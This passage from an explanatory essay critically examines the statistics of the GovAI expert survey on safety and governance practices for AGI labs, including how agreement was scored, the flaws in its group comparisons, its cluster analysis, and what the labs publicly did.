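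The two groups of respondents were also very different. In the larger survey, 77% worked at universities or research organisations, and respondents worked in 92 countries. When asked for their main worry about AI, only 3% gave an answer about existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. The question allowed only one main worry, so the other 97% may still have been concerned about existential risk, but it was evidently not the priority of most AI researchers in 2024. People with a record in AGI safety, whom GovAI sought out, would probably have answered differently. The wider field might still have accepted the 50 statements, since a researcher worried about malicious use also has good reason to want labs to test models for dangerous capabilities and screen their customers.

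## How the answers were scored and what the scores show

Schuett and colleagues scored "strongly disagree" as -2, "somewhat disagree" as -1, "neither agree nor disagree" as 0, "somewhat agree" as 1 and "strongly agree" as 2. They summarised the answers to each statement in two ways. Mean agreement is the average score, which excludes "I don't know" because that answer received no score. Total agreement is the share of all answers, including "I don't know", that were "somewhat agree" or "strongly agree".

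The mean score leaves out "I don't know" answers, but total agreement is a percentage of all answers, including those. For example, 38 people responded to the statement that labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model. One strongly disagreed, four somewhat disagreed, eleven took the neutral option, twelve somewhat agreed, four strongly agreed and six did not know. The scores add up to -2 - 4 + 0 + 12 + 8 = 14, and 32 people gave a score, so the mean is 0.44. Sixteen of the 38 agreed, so total agreement was 42%. Without the six "I don't know" answers, it would have been 50%.

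Statements with the same total agreement can also have different mean scores. Total agreement was 57% both for adopting an enterprise risk management framework and for not deploying models much more capable than existing ones, but the means were 1.00 and 0.64 respectively. On the risk management statement, 13 of 51 respondents did not know and only three disagreed. On the deployment statement, four of 37 did not know and six disagreed.

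### What an average assumes

The answers have an order, but the researchers chose the distances between them. Averaging treats the answers as evenly spaced, so moving from "somewhat agree" to "strongly agree" counts as much as moving from neutral to "somewhat agree". Nobody knows whether respondents saw the options that way.

This choice affects some of the rankings. Avoiding hype has a slightly higher mean (1.18) than treating major updates like new models (1.14). Only one person disagreed about hype, but most of those who agreed did so mildly. On updates, 23 people strongly agreed and seven disagreed. If strong answers counted as 3 and -3, updates would rank higher, with a mean of 1.60 against 1.51. The five highest statements would keep their places, and the same five would remain at the bottom.

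Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, reviewed articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales and found that every article analysing ordered answers had treated them as ordinary numbers. They showed that this can produce differences that do not exist, hide ones that do, and reverse the order of two groups. Averaging over many questions does not fix the problem. They recommend ordered-probit models, which assume that each answer reflects a position on a continuous scale and estimate the boundaries between the options. Other methodologists defend averages because standard tests have performed well on this kind of data in many studies. For the GovAI survey, a reader can avoid most of the dispute by looking at the counts, which the survey's paper prints in full.

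### Agreement with all fifty statements

The average of the 50 means was 1.39, a little below the midpoint between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". Total agreement averaged 85.2%. Of the 2,285 ratings, 103 (4.5%) expressed disagreement and 1,284 (56%) were "strongly agree". A majority of those who answered agreed with 49 of the 50 statements, and a majority strongly agreed with 28. Only the statement about notifying other labs lacked majority agreement, though more than three times as many people agreed with it as disagreed.

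The highest and lowest means were as follows.

| Statement | Mean | Total agreement | Agreement without "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.90 | 50 of 51 (98%) | 98% |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.88 | 50 of 51 (98%) | 100% |
| Commission third-party model audits | 1.80 | 50 of 51 (98%) | 98% |
| Place safety restrictions on powerful models | 1.80 | 50 of 51 (98%) | 98% |
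| Commission outside red teams | 1.76 | 50 of 51 (98%) | 98% |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.90 | 37 of 51 (73%) | 77% |
| Notify people whom a model will harm | 0.89 | 20 of 36 (56%) | 71% |
| Let other labs' researchers examine a model | 0.72 | 23 of 39 (59%) | 72% |
| Avoid jumps in capability | 0.64 | 21 of 37 (57%) | 64% |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 0.44 | 16 of 38 (42%) | 50% |

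The "98%" highlighted in the paper's abstract means that one person out of 51 did not agree. Two other statements, on monitoring deployed systems and on reviewing research before publication, reached the same figure. The remaining answer was neutral on assessing risks and on safety restrictions, "don't know" on dangerous capabilities, "somewhat disagree" on audits and monitoring, and "strongly disagree" on red teaming and the review of research. If one fewer person had agreed, any of these figures would have fallen to 96%, so a gap of two percentage points between two required statements is a single person's answer.

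Small differences in the middle of the ranking deserve equally little weight. Twenty-one statements have means between 1.14 and 1.43, and neighbouring means usually differ by 0.01 or 0.02. Their standard errors, which measure how much a mean would typically vary from one random sample to another, are much larger, mostly between 0.12 and 0.16. The data therefore don't show that experts prefer a board risk committee (1.39) to a chief risk officer (1.38).

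### Where respondents were unsure

Only 98 of the 2,285 answers were "I don't know", and 41 of those were responses to five statements. The statement on enterprise risk management had the highest rate of "I don't know" answers, at 25.5%. The other four were about security standards, notifying people whom a model will harm, letting other labs' researchers examine a model (18%), and notifying other labs (16%).

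The statements about dealings between labs are in plain language, so unfamiliar frameworks cannot explain respondents' doubts about them. On notifying other labs, 16 of the 38 people agreed, while 17 chose the neutral answer or did not know. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some respondents may have thought the practice unworkable rather than undesirable. They take the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude on the same day as some evidence that labs already warn each other, though they allow that it may have been a coincidence. The evidence is thin, because a company that learns of a rival's launch in some other way also has a reason to hurry its own. The survey did not ask for reasons, so its results do not show whether respondents doubted that the practice was desirable or that it was workable.

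### How the tests work

The researchers used two tests to compare lab employees with people in academia and civil society, and men with women.

The Mann-Whitney test pairs every answer from one group with every answer from the other and counts how often the first group's answer is higher, with ties counting as half. The total is called U. If the two groups answer alike, U should be about half the number of pairs, and the further it is from half, the stronger the evidence of a difference. The test uses only the order of the answers, so it does not assume that the answer options are equally spaced. Schuett and colleagues used it to compare the groups' answers across all 50 statements together.

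The researchers ran a chi-squared test on each statement separately. The test compares the actual counts with those expected if respondents' answers did not depend on their group. For example, if 40 of 50 people agree with a statement and half of the 50 work at labs, about 20 of the 40 would be expected to be lab employees. The test measures how far the actual number is from that. It becomes unreliable when expected counts are very small, usually taken to mean below five. The survey averaged about two disagreeing answers per statement, so many of the expected counts were that small.

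At the usual 5% threshold, 50 tests of groups that don't differ would produce two or three "significant" results by chance on average. The Holm-Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by using stricter thresholds. The smallest p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were alike) must fall below 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest below 0.05 divided by one less than that number, and so on until one fails. The first threshold is 0.017 for three comparisons between sectors, and would be 0.001 for a family of 50 tests, one per statement.

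### Did lab employees agree more?

Schuett and colleagues report that lab respondents had a mean of 1.54 across all the statements, against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. The lab mean differed significantly from each of the other two, with p-values below 0.001, but academia and civil society did not differ significantly from each other. Schuett and colleagues list the higher lab mean among their key findings and suggest that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more. They add that such tests can be "capricious" with groups this small. They found no significant difference between the groups on any single statement.

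There are problems with both the test and the numbers behind this result. If it held, it would be notable, since one might expect companies' own employees to be the least keen on constraints.

The test treated each rating as if it came from a different person. With one score per person, 25 lab employees and 13 academics make only 325 pairs, and U cannot exceed the number of pairs. The printed U is 325,295, so the authors must have pooled the individual ratings. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes this error, in which researchers analyse several observations of the same subject as if they were independent. Lazic found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of a leading neuroscience journal and suspected it in a further 36%.

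Ratings by the same person are not independent, because people differ in how freely they say "strongly agree". Someone who says it readily can raise up to 50 ratings. The 25 lab employees gave 1,119 scored ratings, about 45 each. If any two ratings by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, a modest assumption, the standard formula would divide the number of ratings by 1 + 44 × 0.2, or 9.8, so the 1,119 ratings would carry about as much information as 114 independent ones. A p-value that ignores this will be far too small. The simple remedy is to average each person's ratings and compare the 25 averages from labs with those from the other groups.

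The means are a more basic difficulty because they do not match the paper's appendix, which gives each sector's mean for each statement. Averaging the 50 figures for each sector gives different results.

| | AGI labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall mean reported in the paper | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Average of the 50 means in the appendix | 1.42 | 1.45 | 1.34 |

The second row is recalculated from the published table, and Schuett and colleagues do not report this result. By this measure, academics agreed slightly more than lab employees. Academics had the higher mean on 28 statements and lab employees on 20, with two ties. Academics had the higher mean on 23 of the 30 required statements, which everyone answered.

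The gap does not reappear when each statement's mean is weighted by the number of people who scored it. Another table in the appendix gives those numbers for lab employees and for everyone else, and the weighted mean is 1.44 for both groups. In that table, "everyone else" is the 11 academics and 11 people from civil society. If the true means for academics and civil society were 1.16 and 1.36, their combined mean would be between those figures, not 1.44.

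The paper's inconsistent group sizes do not explain the discrepancy either. The lab group has 25 members throughout, but its reported mean of 1.54 is well above the 1.42 or 1.44 calculated from the tables.

One of the test results is also impossible as printed. The paper gives U as 1,106,715 for labs against civil society, but U cannot exceed the number of pairs of ratings between the two groups. Twenty-five lab employees rating 50 statements could give at most 1,250 ratings, and 13 people from civil society at most 650, which makes at most 812,500 pairs. The real limit is lower because people skipped optional statements. Even pairing all 1,119 scored ratings from labs with all 895 from the other 22 people would make only 1,001,505 pairs. The U for labs against academia is within the possible range. The preprint by Schuett and colleagues contains the same means and U values as GovAI's copy,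 so the error is not confined to one file. Its source is not clear from the tables.

The results for gender are puzzling in the opposite direction. The paper reports no significant difference between men and women, either overall or on any statement. But the 50 means in the appendix average 1.55 for women and 1.39 for men, a gap of 0.16, which is wider than the gap between any two of the three sectors calculated the same way. A pooled test that could detect a difference between labs and civil society would be expected to detect this one too. With only 14 women and 32 men, a test that accounted for the number of people might well find no significant difference, which is a good reason not to read much into the gap.

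The claim that lab employees agreed more than the others should therefore be set aside until someone reconciles it with the tables. The tables do support the conclusion that, on average, all three groups agreed strongly and to a similar degree.

### Differences on single statements

The lack of significant differences on individual statements is weak evidence that the groups thought alike. Each group had about 25 people, often fewer, and the correction was strict, so only a very large difference could have been statistically significant.

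Some of the gaps are large enough to justify testing them again. Lab employees were much more willing than everyone else to let researchers from other labs examine a model before deployment (1.22 against 0.25), and more willing to give independent researchers access to deployed models (1.38 against 0.90). They were less supportive of notifying a state actor before deployment (0.55 against 1.23), registering large training runs with one (0.87 against 1.32) and pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear (1.36 against 1.91). Lab employees seem to have preferred scrutiny by fellow researchers to involvement by governments. But this pattern was picked out after seeing the results, and 50 comparisons offer many chances to find one.

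The gap on scrutiny by other labs is about 2.6 times its standard error, and the gap on pausing is about 2.5 times. Either would normally count as significant if it were the only planned comparison, but neither meets the stricter threshold for the largest of fifty comparisons.

### The analyses that added little

Before the survey, the authors registered a plan to use regression, which estimates the effect of one characteristic while holding others constant. It could have shown, for instance, whether sector still mattered once gender was taken into account. Because the sample was too small, they dropped regression and relied on the two tests instead. That was sensible, but pooling the ratings did not increase the sample beyond 51 people.

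The authors carried out a planned cluster analysis to see whether respondents fell into camps. They used k-means, which treats each person as a point whose coordinates are their answers, and sorts the points into a chosen number of groups so that each point lies near the centre of its own group. The coordinates also included sector and gender. They tried every number of groups from two to ten, and two standard checks favoured four. When they compressed the data to two dimensions and plotted it, the four groups were poorly separated.

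Distinct camps, such as one favouring openness and another favouring secrecy, would probably have shown up as clearer groups. But the authors note that the small sample or the scaling of the data could have blurred them. There were at most 51 points in a space of more than 50 dimensions, where almost every point is far from every other, so the analysis is only weak evidence against such camps.

### Agreement and what labs were doing

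An Unjournal evaluator objected that the ratings alone cannot support the authors' claim that labs need to improve their risk management. In a passage quoted in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"*, the evaluator writes that agreement "could indicate a host of different things". An expert might strongly agree that labs should use red teams because none do, or because all of them do and it works, and the score would be the same in both cases.

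The authors' search of public statements by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic is better evidence of a shortfall. All three were working on tests for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had announced a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and had plans for outside audits. The authors found no similar programme or plans at the other two. They found nothing public about emergency response plans or risk assessments before training. None of the labs seemed to have a chief risk officer, an internal audit team or a board risk committee.

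A lack of public information is stronger evidence against some of these practices than others. A company is unlikely to hide that it has a chief risk officer, so finding no mention of one suggests that it didn't have one. But an emergency plan is an internal document, and a lab could have a good one without mentioning it publicly. The authors assumed that Anthropic monitored how people used its models, although they had found no public statement saying so.

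The ratings also give little reason to single out risk management as the area most in need of work. The authors urge labs to set up a board risk committee, a chief risk officer, internal audit and an enterprise risk management framework. These four scored 1.39, 1.38, 1.29 and 1.00, at or below the average for the whole survey. Experts supported them, but less than they supported audits and red teaming. The authors stress them because labs appeared not to have them, which a reader could have learned from the labs' websites without a survey.
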